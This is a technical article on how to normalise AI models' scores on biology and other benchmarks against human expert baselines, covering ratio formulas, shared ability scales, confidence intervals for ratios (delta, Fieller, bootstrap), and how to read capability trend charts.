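In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues argued that the human baseline was too low. They used world records as the upper anchor instead and capped scores at twice the record. Fan then extended the records to all 57 games. Changing the baseline affected rankings as well as scores. MuZero had a higher median than GDI-H3, a system Fan had helped develop, when the baseline was average players, but a lower one when it was world records.

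Capping would not help much in ranking current models on biology tests. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert figure on HPCT, so they would all get the same capped score on that test. Capping is more useful for finding weaknesses, because a capped mean below 1 means that a model is behind the experts on at least one test.

### Extreme values in NatureBench

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *NatureBench* that an average of relative differences could be almost meaningless. They turned 90 papers from six of *Nature*'s sister journals, such as *Nature Methods*, into AI agent tasks, many of them in biology. In each task, the agent gets the paper's data but not its method, and tries to match the published result. The human reference is therefore the work of specialists who had already succeeded, rather than a panel's average.

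The score is the relative difference between the agent's result and the published one, with the sign reversed for measures such as error, where lower is better. A score of 0 means the agent matched the published result. A task with no valid submission gets −1.

| Agent | Median | Mean | Tasks on which it matched or beat the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.007 | −4.54 | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.055 | −2.81 | 44.4% |
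| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.061 | −2.02 | 36.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.142 | −10.11 | 30.0% |

On a typical task, Claude Opus 4.7 came within 1% of the published result, but its mean score was very poor. Wang and colleagues checked every task with an extreme score and found no faults. The extreme scores came from dividing by very small numbers. If a paper reports an error of 0.01 and an agent's error is 0.50, the agent scores −49, and that one task lowers its mean over 90 tasks by more than 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best mean of the 12 agents tested, although Claude Opus 4.7 did better on both other measures.

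The penalty for failure makes the problem worse, because a model that submits nothing valid scores −1, while a poor but valid attempt can score −49. Kimi K2.6's mean is −10.11 with its failures included and −10.88 without them, so failing raised its average.

Wang and colleagues therefore rely mainly on two success rates: the share of tasks on which an agent at least matched the paper, and the share on which it beat the paper by more than 10%. They use the median as a secondary measure and give the mean only for completeness. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest rate on the stricter measure too, at 17.8%.

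Success rates can't grow without limit, because each task counts as either a success or a failure. The drawback is that a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. The 10% margin is also impossible to meet if a paper reports an accuracy above about 91%.

For biology tests with expert baselines, the equivalent of a success rate is the number of tests on which a model scores above the baseline, such as seven of nine. Nearly all the normalisation formulas give the same count, so it is useful to report alongside any average.

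### Reference scores that change

During Beam's development, Reflection needed a single score to compare versions of the model on qualities such as safety and following instructions. It used the same two-anchor formula as the Atari researchers, but both anchors were other AI models. The lower was a model that Beam was meant to match or beat, and the upper was a stronger model that was the current target. Reflection didn't cap the results, so a version could score below 0 or above 1.

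As Beam improved, Reflection replaced the upper anchor with stronger models. Suppose a version of Beam scores 60% on a test where the lower anchor scores 40%. If the upper anchor also scores 60%, the version's normalised score is 1.0. With a new upper anchor that scores 80%, it falls to 0.5. Reflection notes that its combined scores are directly comparable only if they use the same anchors.

A combined score also changes when the expert baselines change. If SecureBio tested a new group of virologists who scored higher on average, every model's combined score would fall. An evaluator who adopts a new baseline should recalculate the older models' scores and label each published figure with the baseline version it uses.

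Two-anchor scores also have hidden weights, which are inversely proportional to the distance between the anchors. If the anchors are 50% and 52% on one test and 30% and 60% on another, a percentage point on the first test counts 15 times as much as one on the second. Such a narrow gap could occur on a four-option biology test where experts barely beat random guessing. It's safer to leave such a test out of the average and report it separately.

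### Choosing which tests to include

Even with sensible weights, the result depends on which tests an evaluator includes. VCT and HPCT both cover practical laboratory work with viruses, so including both gives virology extra influence. Beam's ratio to expert averages 1.97 across MBCT, VCT and HPCT. It falls to 1.84 if the evaluator first averages the two virology tests and then averages that figure with MBCT.

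Reflection's internal score deals with overlap by averaging the tests within each category and then averaging the categories, so adding another safety test doesn't give safety more weight. Someone still has to choose the categories, but it's easier to argue about whether virology should count for half the total than about weights that come from expert scores.

Overlapping tests also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated tests. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) point out in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that if results on different tests tend to rise and fall together, treating them as independent understates the uncertainty of their average.

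They also recommend trying different weights to see whether the conclusion changes. For raw scores on Reflection's four tests, Kimi K3 stays ahead of Beam unless the two virology tests together get more than about 89% of the weight. A reader who cares mostly about virology learns more from this threshold than from a single average.

Another approach is to average each model's rank across the tests. This avoids the problem of different scales but, as Longjohn and colleagues note, discards the size of the gaps between models' scores. On HPCT, the top five models were within one point of each other, so ranking first rather than fifth there means almost nothing.

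Missing results can distort an average too. Beam's mean ratio over all four tests is 2.15. Without MBCT, its weakest test relative to experts, the mean would be 2.38. A developer could therefore raise a model's average by not running a test or not reporting the result. When models have results for different tests, the simplest fair comparison uses only the tests they have in common.

An expert-normalised average leaves out tests that have no expert baseline. Paying a specialist to answer short questions costs much less than paying one for five hours of laboratory programming, so the tests that remain are disproportionately knowledge tests.

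Beam ranked first of 13 models on HPCT and joint third on VCT, but eleventh on both of the ABC-Bench tasks that Reflection used, which require an agent to design DNA fragments or disguise sequences. Reflection gives expert figures only for the four knowledge tests, so an expert-normalised average based on its report would leave out the agentic tasks, on which Beam did worst relative to other models.

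Liu and colleagues published expert scores for ABC-Bench. On the screening task, Beam's 27.9% is about 1.3 times their expert mean of 22%, a far lower ratio than on VCT and HPCT. The comparison is rough because Reflection's jury of AI models may not have marked the experts' work. Evaluators should list any tests excluded for lack of a baseline, with their raw scores, next to the average.

### Linking tests through a shared ability scale

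The main alternative to averaging is to estimate a single underlying ability for each model from all its results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed this method for AI tests in general, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The central equation is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α is the test's slope, and "e" is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the expert baseline. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. In log-odds, the equation is ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] = α(*C* − *D*), which is the Rasch model with a slope added.

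The slope measures how sharply a test separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests that have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on the first test, but only about 13 on the second.

Models that have taken more than one test link the tests. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second, so the second is harder by one log-odds unit. Model Y has taken only the second test and scores 50%. It must be one unit more capable than X, and the equation predicts that it would score 73% on the first test. In the same way, a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

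This method makes missing results much less of a problem. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer tests, which is too little information to place a model reliably. Epoch AI now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are a poor measure of capability.

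The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with an ECI of 160 is therefore half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the score does not show how the model compares with human experts.

### What the shared scale assumes

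The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every test, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on a software-engineering test and worse on one that involved images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, the ECI draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. A model with a high ECI could still be mediocre at virology, so a biology evaluator would have to fit the equation to biology tests alone.

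Fitting the equation doesn't correct for overlap between tests either. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, because the method uses each test's overall score rather than answers to individual questions. They also suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models have done well yet.

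The ECI depends on the quality of its input scores as much as a simple average does. Epoch AI rescales tests so that random guessing scores zero, according to its *Included benchmarks*. According to *Frontier Lag*, the ECI uses each model's best score on a test across different settings, such as the amount of reasoning allowed. This is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but it would give models an advantage over experts who had only one attempt.

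Different versions of the method can also produce different rankings. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of individual tasks and relates it to how long people take to complete them. It ranks Claude 4.5 Opus above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's index ranked them in the opposite order.

### Placing experts on the scale

An evaluator could treat the experts as one more test-taker, with the expert baseline as their score on each test. This would place the experts on the same scale as the models. Each model's distance from the experts would then be a single expert-normalised figure, calculated without averaging ratios. Tests without an expert baseline could still help to place the models on the scale.

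The equation could also predict how experts would score on a test they haven't taken. On Reflection's four tests, Beam's log-odds average about 1.15 higher than the experts'. If all tests had a slope of 1, experts should score about 32% on a new test where Beam scores 60%. But the gap ranges from 0.65 on MBCT to 1.40 on VCT, which would give predictions of 44% and 27%, so the prediction is too uncertain to replace testing some experts.

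Different tasks also tend to be hard for people and for models. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and score close to chance on specialist science questions outside their field, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can represent both patterns. Restricting the tests to biology should reduce this problem, but the difference in difficulty between using a laboratory robot's programming language and answering a knowledge question may still be larger for a biologist than for a model.

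*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research and development, adapts the ECI for its index. Instead of raw scores, the index uses the amount by which each AI agent beats or falls short of a human-written solution. The human solution is the standard on every task, so it has no position of its own on the scale. This avoids assuming that the people who wrote the solutions were all equally able.

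That assumption would be a serious problem in biology, because different people usually take each test. Treating the experts on MBCT and World Class Biology as a single test-taker would hide any difference between the two groups. It would be better to give each group its own position and use the models to link the tests.

Reflection's figures allow a rough version of this. Beam, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max did worse on World Class Biology than on MBCT by 0.4 to 0.6 log-odds units, while the experts did worse by about 1.1. If the models' results are a fair guide to how much harder World Class Biology is, the experts who took it were weaker, relative to their test, than those who took MBCT, which partly explains why every model scored two or three times as high as the experts. But models may have an advantage on questions about very rare knowledge, in which case the low baseline is accurate. The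 same biologists would have to take both tests to show which explanation is right.

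## Carrying the baseline's uncertainty into the result

Every expert baseline is an estimate. A different dozen biologists or a different hundred questions would have produced a different baseline and changed every score normalised to it. A careful comparison therefore needs a range as well as a single figure.

### Where the error comes from

Chance affects a comparison with experts through which experts took the test, which questions were on it, and how the model answered on a given run. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, measured all three effects on a test of detective puzzles. Five people and a range of AI models answered 37 questions, and two of the models answered them five times. The best estimates put GPT-4.1 at the 53rd percentile of human performance and GPT-5 at the 98th.

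The ranges in the table show how far chance could have moved these figures. They come from a *bootstrap*, which involves many rounds of drawing a new sample at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result. Each range contains 95% of the recalculated results.

| What they resampled | GPT-4.1's percentile | GPT-5's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 45 to 61 | 96 to 98 |
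| Questions | 34 to 71 | 90 to 100 |
| People | 1 to 82 | 93 to 100 |
| All three | 0 to 91 | 86 to 100 |

When only the variation between runs is counted, GPT-4.1 is close to an average person. With all three sources of uncertainty included, it could be anywhere from worse than nearly everyone to better than nine people in ten. GPT-5 is still well above average, even with only five people in the baseline.

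Many charts show only the variation between runs because it is the easiest to measure; an evaluator can run a model ten times overnight, but recruiting another ten virologists takes months. On the ABC-Bench chart, for example, Liu and colleagues give each model an error bar based on its ten runs and draw the expert mean as a plain dashed line. A reader who compares the two is treating the expert mean as exact. Franz (2007) calls this the "zero-variance method" in *Ratios*, a guide for researchers, and advises against it.

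Error bars based on repeated runs can be very small because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on VCT as 52.0% ± 0.3%. But if the 322 questions are treated as a sample of all the virology questions SecureBio could have asked, the standard error from that sampling is up to 2.8 points, about nine times as large. (A *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited sample would give.) On World Class Biology, it is about 5 points if the 96 questions are treated as independent. It could be higher, because the questions come in 46 sets about shared scenarios, according to Reflection, and someone who misunderstands a scenario may get several questions wrong.

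Whether to include this error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the broader set of similar questions. A claim about "virology troubleshooting" concerns the broader set, so it needs the wider interval that includes this error.

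Leaving out sources of error can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed a command-line task leaderboard whose published intervals reflected only the variation between reruns. Those intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing added the variation between tasks and between the software setups used to run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing recommends reading rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

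### Formulas for the combined error

Write Var(*s*) for the square of the model score's standard error, and Var(*e*) for the square of the baseline's. If the two errors are small and independent, the ratio *r* = *s*/*e* has

Var(*r*)/*r*² ≈ Var(*s*)/*s*² + Var(*e*)/*e*²

and the share of headroom *h*, with a ceiling of 1, has

Var(*h*) ≈ Var(*s*)/(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *s*)²Var(*e*)/(1 − *e*)⁴.

Statisticians call this approach the delta method. It treats each formula as a straight line over the range of the errors.

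The ratio's error depends on each score's error as a percentage of that score. If the model's score has a 10% error and the baseline has a 30% error, the ratio's error is √(10² + 30²), or about 32%. Running the model more often would hardly reduce this error, because even a perfectly measured model score would leave an error of 30%.

For the share of headroom, the factor (1 − *s*)² shrinks the baseline's contribution as the model approaches a perfect score, because a perfect model covers all the headroom whatever the experts scored.

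The variance of the plain difference is Var(*s*) + Var(*e*). The variance of the log-odds gap is approximately Var(*s*)/[*s*(1 − *s*)]² + Var(*e*)/[*e*(1 − *e*)]².

Independence is a fair assumption for errors from the choice of experts and from the model's runs. It usually fails for errors from the choice of questions, because a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores. The full formula for the ratio's relative variance subtracts 2Cov(*s*, *e*)/(*se*), where the covariance, Cov, measures how much the two errors move together. If question sampling gives the model's score a 9% error and the baseline a 19% error, the ratio's error is 21% when the two errors are independent but 16% when their correlation is 0.5.

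### ABC-Bench's expert scores

Before using a published "±", an evaluator should check whether it gives a standard deviation or a standard error. Liu and colleagues report expert means of 0.33 ± 0.12 on fragment design and 0.20 ± 0.09 on the liquid-handling robot task, and according to the caption these are standard errors. If 0.12 had been the standard deviation of the 12 experts' scores, the standard error would have been only 0.12/√12, or about 0.03.

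The table shows what happens when the baseline moves up or down by one standard error and the model's score stays fixed.

| | Experts | Model | Ratio | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score, robot task | 0.20 ± 0.09 (9 people) | 1.00 | 5.0 (3.4 to 9.1) | 1 (no change) |
| Beam, fragment design | 0.33 ± 0.12 (12 people) | 0.82 | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.9) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.77) |

These bands extend one standard error either side, so they contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time, not 95%. The ratio's bands are also lopsided, because lowering a small denominator changes the result more than raising it by the same amount.

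The share of headroom looks much more precise than the ratio partly because its band leaves out the error in the model's own score. Beam passed 23 of 28 attempts, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 if the attempts were independent. They were repeated tries at ten targets, so the real figure may be higher. The baseline accounts for about 94% of the variance in the ratio, so adding the model's error barely changes that band. It accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the share of headroom, whose band widens to between 0.62 and 0.85.

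A perfect score is also uncertain. Ten perfect runs give a standard error of zero, but a model with a 25% chance of failing each run would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

None of these bands accounts for the mismatch between Beam's pass-or-fail marking and the experts' partial credit. The matched ratio of about 10 is far above the band of 1.8 to 3.9. It is also very uncertain. Only one of the 12 experts got a perfect score, so the true expert pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 35%, and the ratio anywhere from 2.3 to 55.

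### When the approximation fails

The delta method works badly when the baseline's standard error is large relative to the baseline. Franz recommends it only if the standard error is less than a third of the denominator, which here is the baseline. On ABC-Bench this ratio is 0.32 for the screening task, 0.36 for fragment design and 0.45 for the robot task, so only the screening task meets the condition.

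For the robot task, the delta method gives the ratio of 5.0 a standard error of 2.25. With only nine experts, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from just below zero to 10.2. The values below 1 are impossible for a perfect model, since experts can't average more than 100%.

*Fieller's interval* avoids this by testing each possible ratio separately. If the true ratio is *r*, then *s* − *re* should be zero apart from chance. The interval contains every *r* for which

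|*s* − *re*| ≤ *t*√[Var(*s*) + *r*²Var(*e*)],

where *t* is the number of standard errors for the chosen confidence level, about 2.2 for 12 experts and 2.3 for nine. (This version also assumes independent errors.) Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose solutions are the ends of the interval.

For Beam's published score on fragment design, Fieller's 95% interval is 1.3 to 12.5. The delta method gives 0.4 to 4.5, and both limits are too low. The lower limit is below 1, which implies that Beam might be worse than the experts, even though the difference between their scores is 3.5 times its standard error. The upper limit excludes higher ratios that are consistent with the data.

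On the robot task, Fieller's method gives a lower limit of about 2.5 and no upper limit, because the 95% interval for the expert mean just reaches zero. The unrounded figures might give a finite upper limit, but it would be above 100. The unbounded interval correctly reflects how little can be learned about the size of the ratio from nine low scores. Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall far short of its stated confidence level.

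A bootstrap is a better choice when the evaluator has the individual scores, especially if they are as uneven as the ones on fragment design. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw as many experts as there were, with replacement, keeping each person's answers together.
2. Draw the questions in the same way, and use the same draw for the experts and the model.
3. Draw the model's runs.
4. Recalculate the baseline, the model's score and the ratio.

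After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Drawing the same questions for the model and the experts accounts for the correlation that the simple formulas leave out. If each expert answered only a matched subset, the model's score must be calculated on the same subsets in every round.

Resampling the 12 expert scores for fragment design inferred earlier (seven at about zero, four at about 0.75 and one at 1) gives an expert mean between 0.13 and 0.56. If Beam's own score is held fixed, its ratio to that mean is between 1.5 and 6.6. The median is even less stable. It is zero in about 62% of the resampling rounds and at least 0.75 in about 19%, so another 12 similar experts could easily have produced a very different median.

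Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust the bootstrap for ratios. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports that simple bootstrap intervals reach their stated confidence level with smaller samples than delta-method intervals. Franz found that standard bootstraps also fail if the denominator can't be told apart from zero, and that their intervals are slightly too narrow with fewer than 15 observations. All three ABC-Bench panels are smaller than that. For panels of this size, Fieller's interval is the safer default, and a bootstrap is a useful check.

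### Why expert percentiles jump

Liu and colleagues point out that their percentiles fall at only a few levels, such as the 58th and 92nd, because so few experts took each task. There is a small inconsistency in their table, which puts some models at the 90th percentile on the robot task. Beating eight of nine experts would put a model at the 89th percentile, and the 90th would require a panel of ten.

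The marking may explain why four experts bunched between the 58th and 92nd percentiles on fragment design. Reflection describes four automatic checks on each submission, so an expert who passed three would score 0.75. Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.75 and Qwen3.5 averaged 0.76, each with a standard error of 0.02, so another ten runs could have swapped their percentiles.

The result also depends on how ties are counted. Psychologists who publish norms for questionnaires often count a tie as half a win, as *National Norms and Differential Item Functioning Tests of the Parent-Report MFQ* does for a questionnaire about children's moods. If Kimi K2.5 tied with all four experts, this rule would put it at the 75th percentile instead of the 58th.

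Percentiles also need confidence intervals because they depend on which experts were sampled. Voncken, Albers and Timmerman (2018), in *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores*, make the same case for psychological tests, where a person's result depends on the sample of people used to set the norms. The Agresti–Coull interval, a standard method for proportions, gives 32% to 81% for a model that beat 7 of 12 experts and 62% to 100% for one that beat 11, so the two ranges overlap considerably. Even if a model beat all nine experts on the robot task, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would beat at least 72% of similar people.

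### Errors that every model shares

Every model's score on a test is divided by the same expert baseline. If that baseline is too low, every ratio is too high by the same proportion, so the models' ranking does not change.

Separate error bars can make two models look harder to tell apart than they are, because both scores are divided by the same baseline. On the robot task, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1.00 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.73. Moving the baseline by one standard error in either direction gives normalised scores of 3.4 to 9.1 for Gemini and 2.5 to 6.6 for Kimi. These ranges overlap heavily, but Gemini's ratio is always 1.37 times Kimi's because the baseline cancels out. Only the error in the models' own scores matters for this comparison. Longjohn and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference between two models directly, since their 95% intervals can overlap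 even when the difference is real.

Shared error also means that models scoring above the same baseline do not each provide independent evidence that AI outperforms experts. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert figure on HPCT, but a single weak group of experts could explain all 13 results.

Comparisons across tests don't have this protection, because each test has its own baseline error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's ratio is 5.0 on the robot task and 2.8 on fragment design. If the robot baseline were one standard error higher and the fragment-design baseline one standard error lower, the ratios would be 3.4 and 4.5, and the order would reverse. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two ratios is about the size of its own standard error. The data therefore don't show that the model's lead over experts is larger on the robot task. (Some experts did more than one task,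 so the baseline errors may partly move together, which would make the comparison a little firmer.)

When normalised scores are averaged across tasks, uncertainty in a single baseline can change how the models rank. Over ABC-Bench's three tasks, the mean ratio of model score to expert baseline is 2.64 for Kimi K2.5 and 2.58 for Qwen3.5. Raising the baseline for the robot task alone by one standard error puts Qwen3.5 ahead, by 2.29 to 2.26.

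### How to report the interval

A reader needs both raw scores, their standard errors, the number of experts and the number of questions each one answered. The report should also give the interval's confidence level, how it was calculated and which sources of error it covers. According to a checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), authors should state whether error bars show a standard deviation or a standard error, and should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For ratios, this means giving the lower and upper limits separately instead of a single "±".

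Gemini's robot result could be reported as follows: "The model scored 1.00 in each of ten runs, and nine experts averaged 0.20 (standard error 0.09). The model therefore scored at least 2.5 times as high as experts (95% Fieller interval, covering expert sampling only), with no reliable upper limit." This is less striking than "five times expert level", but results from another nine experts would be much less likely to contradict it.

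If the expert scores have no published standard error, an evaluator can still report how far the baseline would have to move to change the conclusion. Beam scored 61% on HPCT, where the expert figure is 31%. Beam beats the experts unless their true figure is 61% or higher. It falls just short of doubling their score, and would reach double only if the true figure were 30.5% or lower.

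## Reading trends over time

Evaluators often plot expert-normalised scores against models' release dates to show when AI passed human experts and how quickly it is pulling ahead. The formula and baseline they choose affect the shape of the whole curve. A chart that spans several years may also combine results from different testing methods or editions of a test.

The main example in biology is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The Institute tested the models' biology knowledge with a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques, and used a similar set for chemistry.

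### Recovering the raw scores

On the biology questions, models went from −0.4 relative to the expert baseline in 2022 to +0.6 in 2025. The Institute must have charted the relative difference, (*s* − *e*)/*e*, because the baseline was 38% and a plain difference of −0.4 would give the 2022 models an impossible score of −2%. A reader can therefore recover the raw score by adding 1 to the charted value and multiplying the result by the baseline.

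| Questions | Experts | Charted value | Model's raw score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 2022 | 38% | −0.4 | 23% | −15 points |
| Biology, 2025 | 38% | +0.6 | 61% | +23 points |
| Biology troubleshooting, 2025 | 44% | almost +0.9 | about 84% | +40 points |

The troubleshooting result is easy to misread. The Institute writes that the best systems score "almost 90% higher relative to human experts (absolute score 44%)". A chart caption confirms that the 44% is the experts' score. The 90% must be a relative difference, because a lead of 90 percentage points would mean a raw score of 134%.

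The Institute also gives two figures for its biology baseline, 38% in the caption and approximately 40–50% for PhD holders in the text. The range could loosely summarise the biology and chemistry baselines of 38% and 48%, but the Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* applies it specifically to biology PhD holders on the biology questions. The figures may instead differ because the 38% group included people without PhDs, since the Institute also accepted equivalent professionals, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy.

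The caption's figure is the right one for recovering raw scores because the Institute plotted the curve against it. But a comparison with PhD holders alone might look different. If they scored 45%, the model's 61% would put it 0.35 above them instead of 0.6.

### Curves with different upper limits

The Institute also tested whether models could troubleshoot experiments from images, such as a photograph of a petri dish. It plotted scores on three of these tasks relative to expert baselines of 42%, 48% and 64%. For an expert baseline *e*, a perfect score is (1 − *e*)/*e* above the baseline, so each curve has a different upper limit.

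| Expert baseline | Highest possible value | Raw score needed to reach +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | +1.38 | 63% |
| 48% | +1.08 | 72% |
| 64% | +0.56 | 96% |

A value of +0.5 therefore means that a model loses more than a third of the marks on one task and almost none on another, so the heights of the three curves don't show which task the models do best on.

The same problem affects the Institute's comment that chemistry is "quickly catching up" with biology. A model that scored 65% on both question sets would be 0.71 above the experts in biology but 0.35 above them in chemistry. A lower chemistry curve could mean that models know less chemistry or that the chemistry experts did better on their test. A chart of raw scores, with a horizontal line for each expert baseline, would let readers tell which.

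### How the formula sets the apparent speed

Suppose a model's raw score rises by ten points on two tests, one where experts score 20% and one where they score 80%.

| Formula | Increase when experts score 20% | Increase when experts score 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ratio to expert | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Share of headroom | 0.125 | 0.50 |

Ratios make progress look four times as fast on the hard test as on the easy one, while shares of headroom make it look four times as fast on the easy test. The Institute's charts use the relative difference, which gives the same slopes as ratios, so a ten-point gain raises the biology curve by 0.26 and the chemistry curve by 0.21.

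Changes in slope can mislead too. Suppose a model improves steadily, with its log-odds rising by one unit every year. Starting from 12%, its score would rise to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and then 95%. The yearly gains are about 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down. The ratio and the share of headroom show the same pattern, because each only stretches and shifts the raw scores. The log-odds gap would show a straight line. A reader should check whether a slowdown also appears in log-odds before concluding that progress has slowed.

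A doubling time also makes little sense for a score that can't exceed 100%. The trends report's summary says that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, but this refers to the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In biology, the best models went from 0.6 to 1.6 times the expert baseline in about three years, which is roughly one and a half doublings. Their score can't double again, because that would take a raw score of 122%.

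### When models passed the experts

The date when models pass the experts depends on the choice of baseline, but not on whether the comparison uses the difference, ratio, share of headroom or log-odds gap. The Institute reports that models first beat experts on its biology questions at the beginning of 2024, on troubleshooting in mid-2024 and on the image-based tasks in mid-2025.

If a model's score is rising by *b* points a month, raising the baseline by *d* points delays the crossing by about *d*/*b* months. If scores on the biology questions rose steadily from 38% at the start of 2024 to 61% in October 2025, they gained about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, they would have passed a baseline of 40% about two months later than a baseline of 38%, and a baseline of 50% about eleven months later. If the baseline has a standard error of 5 points, the 95% range for the crossing date is about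 nine months either way.

(Real scores jump when a company releases a new model, so a small change in the baseline may leave the date unchanged or move it to the next release.)

The choice of statistic can matter even more. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched the median virologist on VCT. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 was only the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist who had taken the test. The date when AI "passed the experts" in virology therefore differs by almost two years, depending on whether the baseline is the median expert or the best one.

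The date when models passed the expert baseline also depends on whether one model or every leading model must beat it. The Institute found one model that beat experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by the time of its report every leading model it tested could do so. The earlier date applies to claims about what the most capable system can do, and the later date to claims about what any user of a leading model can get.

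### What best-so-far lines hide

The Institute's charts include lines showing the best score achieved up to each date. These lines can only rise or stay flat, so they don't show when newer models do worse than older ones.

SecureBio's results on World Class Biology show such a decline. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, lower than three earlier OpenAI models scored when SecureBio left out the questions they refused: GPT-5.2 (56.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%). A line showing the best score so far would have stayed at 63.2% when GPT-5.5 was released.

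Part of that decline comes from how SecureBio counted refusals. The three earlier models refused about 16% of the time, and counting refusals as wrong would lower GPT-5.2 Pro's score from 63.2% to about 53%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's. The 63.2% score also has a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 or less for the others.

Best-so-far lines tend to pick out uncertain scores like this one, because a lucky result stays on the line until another model beats it. If the scores of ten equally able models each have a run-to-run standard error of 2 points, the highest will be about 3 points too high on average, and this error grows as more models are tested.

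Refusals can also make a record appear in the wrong year. On MBCT, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions but did better on the rest than GPT-5.5 did on the whole test, though the questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier than average. GPT-5.5 set a new record in April 2026 if refusals count as wrong, but if they are excluded, the record dates from Opus 4's release in May 2025 and no model has beaten it since. SecureBio plots models that refuse more than a quarter of a test as transparent points, which warns readers without hiding the result.

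### Changes in testing effort

Scores can rise over time because of better testing as well as better models. In its cybersecurity work, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one model, and the model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The same gain on the biology questions would raise the charted score by 0.26, about a quarter of the rise between 2022 and 2025. If evaluators put more effort into testing each new generation of models, part of the upward trend will come from that effort.

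Computing budgets have a similar effect. In November 2025, the Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for models limited to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) per task. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), two later models solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with this limit. Without it, their success rates would have been too high for the Institute to calculate a reliable task length. A trend in biology agents' scores likewise applies only to the computing budget the agents had.

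Technical faults can look like a loss of ability. *LABBench2* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro's interface didn't accept the file types used in the benchmark's DNA and protein tasks, which artificially lowered the model's score when the sequences came as files.

The Institute dates each point by the model's original release, but for models from before 2025 it sometimes tested a later version. If an update had improved a model, the improvement would appear on the chart at the earlier date. The Institute acknowledges that this may make progress look slower than it was. It could also make the early-2024 crossing look too early.

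SecureBio tests all the models on its public dashboard with identical settings, which removes most of the variation in testing effort. But fixed settings may understate what newer models can do, since these models can often make use of more time and better tools. An evaluator with the resources should plot one line for fixed settings and another for the best result under any settings.

### Saturation

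A test is saturated when leading models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Saturation is different from reaching human level. On VCT, for example, models had already passed the experts by a wide margin when GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, which still left plenty of room to improve.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used text-based tests and found that 29 were saturated. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get *R*. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), is near 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart.

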